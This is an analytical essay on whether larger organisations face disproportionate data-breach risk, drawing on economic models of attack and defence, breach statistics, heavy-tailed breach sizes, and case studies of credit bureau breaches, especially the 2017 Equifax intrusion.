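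These calculations probably exaggerate the danger because real attempts are rarely independent. Geer and colleagues mention that the US Department of Defense receives 36 million potentially malicious emails a day. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, about 36 would succeed every day. But many of those emails are presumably copies of the same few designs, and a filter that stops one copy stops the rest. If all 100 attempts in the earlier example were identical, the chance of a break-in would stay at 1 percent. The danger to a large holder therefore depends on how many different attempts it faces, and a valuable prize gives attackers a reason to devise new ones.

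The same arithmetic applies to entry points. If a well-written phishing email has a 1 percent chance of fooling any given employee, and the attacker needs to fool only one, a company with 100 employees has a 63 percent chance of letting the attacker in. A company with 1,000 employees is almost certain to. Adding security staff doesn't help much if the rest of the company grows just as fast and each new employee is another person the attacker could fool.

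Large organisations also run more software and take longer to repair it. Geer and colleagues use 2019 data on 300 companies. Those with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 47 days longer than those with up to 500 to fix half of the known flaws that nobody had yet exploited, and 157 days longer to fix three-quarters. All companies fixed flaws faster once attackers were using them, but the large ones were still slowest. So the complexity of a large company offsets some of the advantage of its bigger security team.

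### What happens when both sides spend more?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, study a contest in which attacker and defender both increase their efforts. One of their examples is the search for zero-days, which are flaws that the makers and users of the software don't yet know about. Suppose the software has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds and fixes D. If they search independently, the attacker can expect to be left with

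A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. With 10 flaws and equal effort, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, and 0.9 again when each finds nine. When each finds all ten, the attacker has none. More effort on both sides helps the attacker up to the halfway point and the defender after it. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

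An attacker can choose where to strike, so while the defender has covered only a few points, extra effort mostly helps the attacker find the others. As coverage nears completion, fewer gaps remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. A wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much as one along half of it, because invaders can go around the half-wall.

The pattern appears whenever four conditions are met: a fully defended point cannot be breached, the defender can afford to defend every point fully, spending less leaves some points open, and the attacker gains something by breaching just one. The second condition means that perfect security again has a finite price. An attacker with an unlimited budget finds all ten flaws but gains nothing from them if the defender has found them all too.

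So a growing company gains most if what it holds becomes more valuable without adding new ways in. A database can hold ten times as many records without ten times as much software, and every extra dollar of security then takes the defender closer to full coverage. But if the company also doubles its software, N rises to 20. When both sides double their effort, from finding five flaws to finding ten, the attacker expects five usable flaws instead of 2.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search, which is unrealistic for a company that releases software every week. They leave phishing to future work. It is doubtful that a defender can ever reach full coverage against phishing, since an employee who ignores one false email may believe the next.

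Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for the 2026 Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, asks what happens if AI makes it cheap to produce attempts that really are different from one another. An attacker must get past m layers of defence, each of which fails with probability p. The chance that at least one of T independent attempts succeeds is

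1 − (1 − p^m)^T

With one layer, a p of 1 percent and 100 attempts give the 63 percent chance of success from before. A second layer of the same quality, if it fails independently of the first, reduces that chance to about 1 percent. An attacker would then need 10,000 attempts to get back to 63 percent, and a third such layer would reduce the chance to 1 percent again. Each additional 1 percent layer therefore offsets a hundredfold increase in attempts. Weaker layers also help if there are enough of them. In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time reduce the chance that any of five attempts succeeds to one in a thousand. By the same formula, about 17 more of these layers would keep the chance that low against five million attempts.

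If each layer costs about the same, a defender can therefore keep up by adding a fixed amount to its budget each time the number of attacks multiplies by a given factor. This makes the outlook for defenders much better than the 63 percent figure suggests, although Lohn notes that extra defences may slow systems down and annoy users.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn. Once they beat a layer, it stays beaten on later attempts, so ten layers take only about ten times as many attempts as one. Detection restores the defender's advantage, because each attempt may expose the attacker, and the defender can then repair everything the attacker had broken. With 15 layers, an average of 20 attempts to beat each one, and a 5 percent chance of detection per attempt, the chance that even one of 100,000 separate attackers gets through unnoticed is less than 5 percent. Doubling the number of layers,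 the attempts needed for each, or the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in 100 million.

Numbers this small depend on the layers failing independently, which they often won't. An administrator's stolen password might open all of them at once. Suppose that happens in one attempt in a thousand, and that otherwise each layer fails 1 percent of the time. Two layers then leave a 10.4 percent chance of a break-in over 100 attempts, compared with about 1 percent if the layers failed independently. A third layer lowers the chance only to 9.5 percent, so the defender would do better to spend the money for that layer on protecting the password.

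## Are larger organisations breached more than their size explains?

In the models, whether a large holder keeps up depends on how attackers respond and how much resistance its spending buys. Records of past breaches give some idea of what happens in practice, but they mostly omit failed attacks, which a proper test of claim (a) would need.

### Incidents per firm and per dollar

The broadest figures come from the *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. It covers 2008 to 2024 and draws on a database of more than 150,000 publicly reported security incidents, which include ransomware, accidental disclosures and stolen devices as well as break-ins. Businesses with less than $100 million in annual revenue have the most incidents, but they far outnumber larger ones, so Cyentia also compares the incidents in each revenue tier with the number of firms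 in it. In the table, a multiple of 1 means that a tier has as many incidents per firm as businesses in general.

| Annual revenue | Multiple at the start (about 2009) | Multiple at the end (2024) | Approximate growth in incidents per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0.24 | 0.53 | 15 times |
| $10 million to $100 million | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9 times |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 17 | 7.2 | 2.8 times |
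| $1 billion to $10 billion | 110 | 32 | 1.9 times |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 530 | 77 | none |
| Over $100 billion | 3,600 | 620 | 1.1 times |

Cyentia's multiples make sense as each tier's share of incidents divided by its share of firms. On that reading, a company with more than $100 billion in revenue has about 620 times as many incidents as the average firm, and nearly 1,200 times as many as a firm in the bottom tier. Cyentia's text describes the 620 as a count of incidents for each company in the top tier. That can't be right, because it would also mean 3,600 incidents per company at the start, when the whole database was gaining only about 1,800 a year.

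Cyentia doesn't calculate an elasticity, but its multiples are enough for a rough estimate. If typical revenue rises about tenfold from each tier to the next, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the six multiples gives an elasticity of about 0.8 at the start of the period and 0.6 at the end. The top and bottom tiers have no outer limit, so their typical revenue is a guess. Leaving them out gives 0.8 and 0.5.

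The later figure matches the 0.6 that Wheatley and colleagues found for breaches against market value, though their data run from 2006 to 2015, closer to the start of Cyentia's series. At an elasticity of 0.8, a company with ten times the revenue of another has about 37 percent fewer incidents per dollar of revenue. At 0.6, it has about 60 percent fewer. On either figure, large companies have far more incidents than small ones, but fewer relative to their revenue.

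The very largest companies may be an exception. The multiple rises eightfold between the top two tiers, and revenue may rise by less, since few companies earn far more than $100 billion. If revenue rises fivefold, the elasticity over that step is about 1.3. But the top tier has so few companies that a handful with frequent incidents could account for the increase.

### Did large companies become safer?

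The gap between large and small firms narrowed mostly because small firms began to have, or at least to report, many more incidents. The multiples for large firms fell steeply, but this doesn't show that their security improved, because each multiple is relative to all firms and the total number of reported incidents rose from about 450 a quarter to about 3,000. The last column of the table adjusts for this by multiplying the change in each tier's multiple by the growth in the total, assuming the number of firms in each tier stayed about the same. By this estimate, incidents per firm barely changed in the top two tiers and rose about fifteenfold in the bottom one.

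Cyentia also models the chance that a firm has at least one incident in a year. That chance did fall for the largest companies, those above $100 billion. The drop is 50 percent in the study's key findings but a third in its body. Cyentia has no data on the cause but suggests that criminals may have turned to easier targets, or that bigger security budgets and stricter regulation may have helped large companies.

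In an appendix, Cyentia gives the relative chance of at least one incident as 0.60 for the smallest tier and 3.46 for the largest, a ratio of about 6 instead of nearly 1,200. The gap shrinks because Cyentia's probability model includes only firms already in its incident database. Leaving out the millions of small firms with no reported incident makes small firms look much riskier than they are. A yearly probability also doesn't count repeat incidents, which are common at large companies. Wheatley and colleagues counted 17 breaches at the bank HSBC.

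Larger firms also lose more per incident. Among firms with revenue of $100 million to $1 billion, Cyentia's median loss is $467,000 and the 95th percentile is $12.3 million. Above $10 billion, the figures are $2.2 million and $266 million. If the larger firms have about a hundred times the revenue, the elasticity is about 0.3 for a typical loss and 0.7 for an extreme one. Adding the elasticity of 0.6 for frequency gives 0.9 and 1.3. The total cost of ordinary incidents therefore seems to grow slightly more slowly than revenue, and that of the worst ones somewhat faster. This is about the strongest support the data give claim (c), but most incidents have no recorded loss, and the figures leave out most of the harm to customers.

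### Are mid-sized firms the easiest targets?

Baksy and Caratelli's model predicts that risk peaks among mid-sized firms, but in Cyentia's figures, incidents per firm rise with each size tier.

Baksy and Caratelli cite two databases in support of their prediction. In a public database of American breach notices, breaches of 1,000 to 10,000 records grew from about 6.3 percent of all breaches to nearly 34 percent, while breaches of more than a million records stayed at about 2 percent. This database doesn't list firm size, so they assume that mid-sized breaches happen mainly at mid-sized firms. In the second database, which does list firm size, firms with 101 to 1,000 employees accounted for about 16 percent of incidents in 2010 and nearly 36 percent in 2022.

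These figures are shares of incidents, not rates per firm. They suggest that mid-sized firms account for a larger share of incidents than they used to, which fits the narrowing gap Cyentia found, but they don't establish that a mid-sized firm is at greater risk than a large one. Baksy and Caratelli argue that mid-sized firms may also be the most likely to leave attacks unreported. If they are right, their prediction is hard to test with breach reports.

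The US Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025) also describes mid-sized firms as vulnerable. It uses scores from CyberCube, a company that rates firms' security for insurers and others. Exposure to attack rises with revenue in every sector and is much higher for financial firms than for most others. Preparedness scores are high for very small firms, lower for mid-sized firms and highest for the largest.

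However, the dip comes at revenues of $1 million to $10 million, which Cyentia would place in its bottom tier. Both scores also come from a model, not from counts of attacks or breaches, so they may partly reflect CyberCube's assumptions about size. The preparedness score includes how susceptible a firm is to attack, so a tiny firm may score well because it has little worth stealing.

Larger firms employ a larger share of their staff in security, according to Baksy and Caratelli, who used LinkedIn profiles to estimate security staffing at nearly 8 million firms. They describe the increase as almost a percentage point for each doubling in size, but their chart of the shares only goes up to 0.6 percent. A more plausible reading of their estimate is about 0.009 of a percentage point per doubling. On that reading, security staffing grows only slightly faster than total staff as firms get larger,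 although the share has risen sharply since the late 2010s at firms with more than 10,000 employees.

A survey avoids some of the problems with public breach reports. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 42 percent of micro businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 46 percent of small, 65 percent of medium and 69 percent of large ones. The share levels off among the largest businesses but doesn't fall. It rises much less with size than in Cyentia's data, partly because the survey also counts attacks that failed, and partly because it counts a company hit a hundred times the same as one hit once. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* points out that organisations can only report what they detect. Large businesses probably detect a larger share of breaches and attacks, in which case the true increase with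 size is smaller still.

### Size or visibility?

Attackers may respond to something that usually comes with size, such as fame. In *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018) studied listed American companies and found that successful attacks were more likely at firms that were larger, more visible and more highly valued, had more intangible assets, and had boards that paid less attention to managing risk. Their revised abstract still lists visibility, intangible assets and board attention but no longer mentions size.

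If visibility matters more than size, the result gives some support to claim (a), because attackers can learn a company's name more easily than the size of its database. Intangible assets are also closer than revenue to what a thief might want. But the sample includes only attacks that became public, and journalists are more likely to hear about a breach at a famous company. The board result suggests that weak defence is part of the explanation, alongside any greater interest from attackers.

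### Most of the records are lost in a few breaches

An incident count gives a stolen laptop the same weight as a theft of 100 million records. Breach sizes have a heavy tail, meaning a few extreme breaches account for a large share of all records lost. In Wheatley and colleagues' data for 2007 to early 2015, breaches of more than 50,000 records made up less than 10 percent of events but about 99 percent of the records lost.

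They fitted a Pareto distribution to these large breaches. In its simplest form, the chance that a breach exceeds x records is proportional to

x^(−α)

so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Their estimate of α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. Ignoring any upper limit, this means that about 27 percent of the breaches above a given size were more than ten times that size in 2007, and about 43 percent in 2015. With α below 1 and no upper limit, the distribution has no finite average, and the average of the breaches seen so far tends to keep rising as more of them occur.

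Wheatley and colleagues estimated an upper limit on breach size of about 200 million records in 2015 and expected it to grow by half in five years. They warned that a breach at an internet giant could exceed it. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) notes that breaches of more than a billion records had already occurred and puts the maximum in the tens of billions. A limit estimated from past breaches is therefore a poor guide to how large a future breach could be.

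*Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) analysed 2,253 American breaches from 2005 to 2015 and found no increase in size or frequency. Breach sizes fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. The median malicious breach exposed 3,141 records, but the fitted distribution is so wide that its average is about 680,000.

With a distribution like that, yearly totals vary widely even when there is no underlying trend. Edwards and colleagues examined an industry report that implied a 282 percent rise in exposed records in one year. In simulations with no trend, the total rose by at least that much in 17.6 percent of year-to-year comparisons.

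Both groups found the frequency of large American breaches stable, and Edwards and colleagues say the tail of their curve can't be distinguished from the Pareto tail in earlier work. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* likewise found that the two shapes fit hacks since 2014 equally well. The groups still disagree about whether large breaches were getting larger. The 2019 study supports Wheatley and colleagues on this, since it found the most extreme breaches growing faster than the rest.

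A heavy tail makes it hard to measure how losses rise with an organisation's size, because the estimate may depend on a few events. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) estimated that the largest possible loss grew with organisation size to the power 1.3, which is faster than proportional. In a later study with Wheatley, which used more data, they estimated an exponent of 0.66 for the ninetieth percentile of breach size. A maximum and a ninetieth percentile aren't strictly comparable, but the change is large enough to reverse the conclusion, from growth that is faster than proportional to growth that is slower.

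Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the lower figure may arise because attackers break into one division of a company at a time. Sony, for example, suffered one breach at its PlayStation Network in 2011 and a separate one at its film studio in 2014. Earlier research found that the size of a firm's largest division grows with the firm's size to the power of about two-thirds, which is close to the exponents Wheatley and colleagues found for both the frequency and the size of breaches.

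If this is right, large companies do better per dollar partly because they don't keep everything in one place, and their breach history would be a poor guide to an organisation that does. Edwards and colleagues speculate that the number of records a company holds grows in proportion to its size, and that breach sizes do too. In that case the impact elasticity would be about 1 instead of 0.66. Adding 0.6 for frequency would give 1.6, well into the range where claim (c) is true.

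### The Canvas breach

The first half of 2026 is an extreme example of a heavy tail. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace for Record* (2026) estimates that 1,803 American data compromises led to 471.2 million notices to victims. There were 297.5 million notices in all of 2025. About 58 percent of the notices in the first half of 2026 came from one breach, at Canvas, an online system that schools use to run courses.

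The figure of 275 million for Canvas is very uncertain. It comes from the attackers, and nobody has independently verified it, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026). Official filings confirm that about 18,400 people were affected. Instructure, which makes Canvas, says the system has more than 30 million users at more than 8,000 institutions. The true number could be well above 30 million if the attackers also took data from old accounts, but it could be far below 275 million.

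Even without Canvas, the Identity Theft Resource Center's total is about 196 million, while the Clearinghouse's is about 68 million. Much of the difference probably comes from two breaches in the Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026), at the clothing company Under Armour (72.7 million notices) and the music service SoundCloud (29.8 million). Neither is among the Clearinghouse's ten largest breaches, although either would have ranked second. The Clearinghouse, which relies on filings that government agencies publish, also found 10 percent fewer breaches than a year earlier, while the Center expected a record year.

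Infosecurity Magazine's *US Data Breaches Hit Record High but Victim Numbers Decline* reports that the number of American victims fell from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 279 million in 2025, while compromises rose by 5 percent. A study that compared large and small holders using only one of those years could therefore reach a very different answer depending on which year it used.

Listed companies accounted for 10.3 percent of compromises in the first half of 2026 but 83.4 percent of victim notices, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center. Their share must include the notices for Canvas, which made up 58 percent of the total, because the two shares add up to more than 100 percent. Without Canvas, listed companies' share falls to about 60 percent, and a compromise at a listed company still led to about 13 times as many notices, on average, as one elsewhere. This could be simply because listed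 companies held more records, and without knowing how many they held, nobody can tell whether they lost a larger fraction.

A company's revenue may also be a poor guide to how much data it holds for other organisations. Instructure, the company behind Canvas, has far less revenue than the largest companies, but thousands of schools had placed their students' data with it. In Cyentia's tiers, the Canvas breach would count as one incident at a company of moderate size.

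### What could distort the estimate?

Small firms' breaches are less likely to become public. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that 36 American states require companies to report breaches to a state agency but only 21 publish the reports, and many breaches affect too few people to require reporting. Edwards and colleagues cite informal surveys in which 60 to 89 percent of security incidents went unreported. If half of the incidents at the largest firms became public but only 5 percent of those at the smallest did, the measured ratio between the top and bottom tiers would be ten times too high, and a measured elasticity of 0.6 would really be about 0.4.

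Changes in reporting could also explain part of the narrowing gap. Cyentia suspects that new disclosure rules have brought many minor losses into the public record. If most of those losses were at small firms, increased reporting accounts for part of the fifteenfold rise in small firms' recorded incidents.

Cyentia suspects that some incidents at subsidiaries appear under the parent company's name, particularly for holding companies. If the data count a parent's fifty businesses as separate firms but attribute all their incidents to the parent, large companies will seem to be breached more often than they are. This could help explain the jump in Cyentia's top tier. Correcting for it would lower the elasticity, as would correcting for under-reporting.

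A large company has more ways in than a small one, so it would have more incidents even if attackers chose their victims at random. Its higher count is therefore weak evidence that attackers prefer more valuable targets. Judging by their methods, attackers also don't seem to put much extra effort into breaching large companies. Cyentia found that misuse of valid accounts, often with stolen passwords, was the leading way into small, medium and large firms alike, which counts somewhat against claim (b). Attacks through trusted suppliers were more common at the largest firms, but these firms have more suppliers.

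The most serious weakness is that revenue is a poor measure of how much data a company holds, and correcting for this could raise or lower the elasticity. If a company's records grew with the square root of its revenue, an elasticity of 0.6 against revenue would be 1.2 against records, and breaches alone would grow faster than the data. If records grew with revenue to the power 1.5, the elasticity against records would be 0.4. The relationship also varies by industry. An oil company may earn hundreds of billions of dollars but hold fewer personal records than a credit bureau with a small fraction of its revenue.

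## What does the credit bureaus' breach record show?

A credit bureau collects records of how people borrow and repay, and sells them to lenders and other businesses. Few private companies hold so much personal data in one place. Because bureaus sell this data, size is a better guide to how much data a company holds among credit bureaus than among oil companies. The three largest bureaus in the United States are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion.

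### Files that people can't withdraw

A credit file typically contains a person's name, addresses, date of birth, Social Security number and history of loans and repayments. Businesses commonly use this data to decide who qualifies for credit, insurance or a job, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2019). *Data Protection* (2018), GAO's report on the Equifax breach, describes how credit bureaus also help government agencies check identities by writing questions that only the real person should be able to answer. A thief who copies the files may therefore also get the answers to those questions.

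Credit bureaus collect information from lenders and sell it to other lenders, so most of the people in the files are not their customers. Someone who distrusts Equifax's security can't move their file to a rival or have Equifax delete it, and staying out of the system would mean living without credit. Americans can freeze their files for free, which limits other parties' access to the data, as the privacy group EPIC explains. A freeze makes it harder to open a loan in someone else's name, but it doesn't stop an intruder from copying the database.

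Regulators weren't checking the bureaus' security closely either. The Federal Trade Commission could punish a bureau for poor security but, according to GAO, had no power to inspect its security beforehand. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could inspect the larger bureaus, but its recent inspections had concentrated on the accuracy of their files and how they handled disputes.

### How attackers got into Equifax

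In March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a free package for building websites, announced a flaw that let outsiders run commands on an affected server. The US government's computer emergency team sent a warning on 8 March. Two days later, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems and found the flaw on the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They used attack software from an unknown source to confirm they could run commands there, but took no data.

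Equifax had passed the warning to its system administrators, but its mailing list was out of date, so the people responsible for the dispute website never received it. A scan of the network a week later also missed the flaw. On 13 May, in what GAO describes as a separate incident, attackers entered through the same website and began to look around.

The website used three databases. While searching for personal data, the attackers found a store of unencrypted usernames and passwords, which gave them access to 48 more databases unrelated to credit disputes. They ran about 9,000 queries in all, or nearly 120 a day, and sent the results out in small pieces over encrypted connections.

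Equifax had a device that should have inspected this traffic, but the digital certificate it needed to read encrypted data had expired. When staff replaced the certificate on 29 July, they saw signs of an intrusion, and they took the website offline the next day. The attackers had been inside for about 76 days. Official accounts differ on how long the certificate had been expired. GAO reported that it expired about ten months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee, in *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), puts the lapse at 19 months. A Senate investigation put it at eight months.

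Equifax told the public on 7 September, 40 days after the discovery. It first counted 143 million affected consumers, and the total later rose to 148 million, or 56 percent of American adults according to the House Oversight Committee. The stolen data included names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Wu Zhiyong* (2020), also lists at least 10 million driver's license numbers, the card numbers and other details of about 200,000 consumers, and data on nearly a million people in Britain and Canada.

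### Why so many safeguards failed together

At least six safeguards could have prevented the breach or made it smaller: the patch warning, the scan for the flaw, traffic inspection, separate databases, protection for stored passwords and a limit on queries. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, all six would fail one time in a million.

Most of these conditions lasted for weeks or months, so an attacker didn't need to hit a rare moment when everything was down, though with enough attempts someone might. Their common cause was probably poor management. The House Oversight Committee found no clear lines of authority between the people who set security policy and the people who ran the systems. It also found more than 300 expired certificates, including 79 for monitoring critical parts of the business. Lohn's case for adding layers of defence is weakest in this situation.

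Growth also seems to have made Equifax easier to attack. The committee blamed the company's aggressive growth strategy and accumulation of data for its complex systems, some of them antiquated, which were hard to secure. Senate investigators found that Equifax had no complete inventory of its equipment and software, so it couldn't be sure where a given flaw was. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the company was adding possible flaws as it added data.

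The 51 databases show why it matters whether data stores are really separate. Equifax had nominally divided its data, but one set of stolen passwords opened most of what the attackers found. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that intruders get into one division at a time, but that doesn't fit Equifax, where little stopped them from moving between divisions.

### Did the attackers choose Equifax or find it?

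The scan on 10 March suggests that the attackers did not set out to rob a credit bureau. If they had, the breach would give some support to claim (a), that attackers go after larger holders more often. Attackers commonly search the whole internet for machines running a vulnerable program, and such a scan would have reached Equifax whatever data it held. The flaw had also been public for only a few days, which left little time to prepare an attack on a particular company, although an attacker who already wanted Equifax's data could have been waiting for such an opening.

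Nobody has publicly established whether the same people carried out the March scan and the May intrusion. The U.S. Department of Justice charged four members of the Chinese military, Wu Zhiyong, Wang Qian, Xu Ke and Liu Lei, with a conspiracy that began on an "unknown date" but no later than 13 May. So the officers or their colleagues may have done the first scan, or they may have learned about the opening from someone else.

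The indictment is much clearer about what happened after the attackers got in. Prosecutors allege that on 13 May one of the conspirators listed the names of tables and columns in a database and looked at a sample of its records. Over the following weeks, the group allegedly mapped the structure of the databases and counted the records in them. This fits an attacker who found out how much data there was, and decided how much effort to invest, only after getting in. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an attacker who had come for a known collection would also need to learn its layout.

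The attackers got in through a publicly known flaw that a patch would have closed, then put substantial effort into keeping access and removing data unnoticed. The U.S. Department of Justice's press statement on the charges, *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*, describes traffic routed through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and logs that the attackers wiped every day.

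The later stages of the attack give some support to claim (b), that attackers spend more on larger holders, but the break-in gives very little. Brolley and colleagues' model also predicts a low-effort break-in when the defence is weak. GAO similarly says that attackers usually build custom tools only when a target's defences justify them. So the Equifax attackers' use of an old flaw doesn't mean they would have given up if it had been patched.

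Prosecutors also charged the four with economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. They treated Equifax's compilation of data and the design of its databases as trade secrets. But the attackers could have formed an intent to benefit China after they saw what they had found. Attorney General William Barr spoke of China's "voracious appetite" for Americans' personal data, according to JURIST's *US indicts four Chinese military members over Equifax hacking* (2020). His remark makes it likely that someone had planned to target a credit bureau, but it doesn't explain why the attackers breached Equifax instead of Experian or TransUnion.

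Most plausibly, the attackers wanted this kind of data, broke into whichever large holder was vulnerable, and then worked hard once they saw how much was there. Geer and colleagues also leaned towards opportunism as the explanation, but it is still partly a guess because no court has tested the charges.

### Where did the data go?

Someone who steals 148 million identities for money would normally try to sell them or borrow in the victims' names. Journalists and researchers who searched criminal markets over the next year and a half found no sign of the Equifax data, and many began to suspect that a government was responsible well before the indictment.

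The fact that the stolen data hasn't surfaced is evidence that a state took it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often stolen data surfaces. Suppose a criminal theft of this size would become visible within two years 80 percent of the time, and a state's theft 10 percent of the time. Someone who began with even odds between the two would then put the chance of a state at about 82 percent after seeing nothing for two years. These rates are invented, and the true rate for criminals could be lower, because a thief might sell the data privately or judge it too dangerous to use after so much publicity. A Social Security number also doesn't show which breach it came from, and other breaches had already exposed many of the same numbers by 2017.

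A state could use stolen credit files without needing to sell them. Its intelligence service could look for officials in debt, or combine the files with other stolen records to identify people who work in secret. Most people in the database wouldn't interest the service individually, but it would want the whole collection because it can't know in advance whose file will matter. The value of a database to a state could well grow faster than the number of people in it, whereas 148 million identities are far more than a criminal gang could use.

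The consequences for victims also differ. A state that keeps the data to itself may cause most of the 148 million people no financial loss but seriously harm a small number of them. Counting stolen records therefore overstates the financial damage and doesn't capture the serious harm to those few.

### What the breach cost Equifax

In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and possibly up to $700 million, to settle with federal regulators and the states. That is about $4 to $5 for each affected person. At least $300 million of it, or roughly $2 per person, was for a fund to compensate consumers. Whether this is too little depends on how much harm people suffered, which is almost impossible to estimate because the stolen data disappeared.

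Equifax also lost some business. According to GAO, the Internal Revenue Service ended one of its contracts with the company, and the IRS, the Social Security Administration and the Postal Service examined Equifax's security and told it to correct several lower-level technical weaknesses.

Richard Smith, chief executive at the time of the breach, told Congress that Equifax had spent about a quarter of a billion dollars on security over the previous three years, or about $83 million a year. In a separate settlement with consumers, the company promised to spend at least $1 billion on security and related technology over five years, or at least $200 million a year. The increase suggests that Equifax could have afforded much more protection before the breach than it chose to buy, since the data hadn't become two and a half times as valuable in the meantime. The two figures may not cover quite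 the same things, however.

Under claim (c), losses per record rise because defence can't keep up. Equifax's defence didn't keep up, but it lacked a current mailing list, a renewed certificate and encrypted passwords, none of which becomes ruinously expensive as a company grows. Equifax hadn't yet reached the point where defence costs climb steeply, as they do in some of the economic models.

### Other breaches came through customers, partners and staff

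The other bureaus have also had breaches, and in several of them the attacker didn't need to break into a bureau.

Hieu Minh Ngo, an identity thief in Vietnam, posed as a private investigator and opened an account with Court Ventures, an American seller of public records. The account also gave access to a partner company's database on about 200 million Americans. Experian bought Court Ventures in March 2012 and kept taking Ngo's payments for most of that year, until the US Secret Service told it who the customer was. The journalist Brian Krebs exposed the arrangement in October 2013.

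Ngo resold the data to more than 1,300 other criminals and earned about $2 million. American tax authorities later linked the sales to false tax returns that claimed $65 million in the names of 13,673 people, or about $4,750 per person. Ngo's earnings were about 3 percent of the amount claimed through that one type of fraud. His buyers left many identifiable victims within a few years, whereas the much larger Equifax theft left almost none.

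In 2014 South Korean prosecutors charged an employee of the Korea Credit Bureau with stealing the details of about 20 million people, some 40 percent of the population. While working at three credit card companies to improve their fraud detection, the employee copied their customers' data onto portable drives and sold it to marketing firms. Schechter and Smith assumed that an insider would usually commit one crime against one employer. A contractor that serves several large companies gives one insider access to all of them, so it aggregates access even if it stores no data itself.

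In 2015 an intruder reached an Experian server holding data on about 15 million people who had applied for service with the phone company T-Mobile. T-Mobile had sent the applications to Experian for credit checks. Experian said that its main credit database was on a different system and that the intruder hadn't reached it.

In 2020, Experian's South African business made a mistake much like the one with Ngo. It gave data on as many as 24 million people and nearly 800,000 businesses to someone posing as a client's representative.

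In July 2025, attackers took data on 4,461,511 people from a third-party application that TransUnion used for consumer support, apparently as part of a wider campaign against customers of the software company Salesforce. TransUnion said that its core credit database was untouched. Later that year 700Credit, which supplies credit reports to car dealers, disclosed that attackers had used a business partner's connection to breach its systems, affecting at least 5.6 million people.

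| Case | Route | Attacker | People affected | Main credit database reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experian, through Court Ventures (exposed 2013) | Account under a false identity | Identity thief | Unknown; about 200 million were searchable | No, the data was a partner's |
| Korea Credit Bureau (2014) | Staff access at three card companies | Insider | About 20 million | No, the data was the card companies' |
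| Experian, T-Mobile applicants (2015) | Intrusion into a server for one client | Unidentified | About 15 million | No, according to Experian |
| Equifax (2017) | Unpatched flaw in a public website | Chinese military officers, as alleged | 148 million | No sign of it, according to Equifax |
| Experian South Africa (2020) | Impostor posing as a client | Fraudster | Up to 24 million | Not by intrusion; Experian handed data over |
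| TransUnion (2025) | Supplier's support application | Criminals | 4,461,511 | No, according to TransUnion |
| 700Credit (2025) | Partner's connection | Unidentified | At least 5.6 million | No, 700Credit resells reports |

The routes to the data in these cases were a fake customer, a trusted employee, an old software flaw, and systems that the bureaus or their partners had connected to personal data for ordinary business reasons. None of the cases is known to have needed a secret software flaw.

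The last column could mean that the bureaus defend their main databases well. If so, attackers looking for an easy theft target other systems, roughly as the economic models predict when one part of a company is much better defended than the rest. It could also mean only that attackers have not needed to break into the main databases. Names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers are enough for most identity theft, and a bureau keeps these in many places besides its main database.

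Whether attackers reach a company's core systems or only the edge may not matter much to the people affected. Equifax reported no sign that the attackers had reached its main credit databases, but they still stole identifying data on more than half the country's adults. These assurances about core systems also come from the companies, which have an obvious interest in giving them.

A credit bureau would find it hard to close off outside access, because its business is letting other companies look up its data. Lenders need to read its files within seconds, so it can't keep them offline as it could a backup. Every client and partner with access is another possible way in for attackers, and a more successful bureau has more such clients and partners.

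### How much can a handful of companies prove?

The table lists four large American cases involving the three big bureaus, all between 2012 and 2025. Three companies over 14 years makes 42 company-years, so each bureau averaged about one serious public breach a decade. With only four events, the true rate could plausibly be anything from once in 4 years to once in nearly 40. That range probably overstates how often breaches happen, because the count starts with the year of the first case.

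Judging whether a serious breach once a decade is a high rate would require comparing the bureaus with companies that earn as much but hold little personal data. If those companies had serious breaches just as often, the bureaus' data wouldn't be leading to more successful attacks, and perhaps not to more attempts either. No such comparison appears to exist. The public record also omits nearly all the attacks that the bureaus stopped.

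The size of the losses is also hard to interpret. If each of the big American bureaus holds files on about 200 million people, Experian lost data on a number equal to about 7 percent of that in 2015, Equifax about 74 percent in 2017 and TransUnion about 2 percent in 2025. Equifax accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the people in those three breaches. Someone studying the bureaus in 2016 would have concluded that even a serious breach exposes a small fraction of what they hold, and the Equifax breach would have nearly reversed that conclusion a year later.

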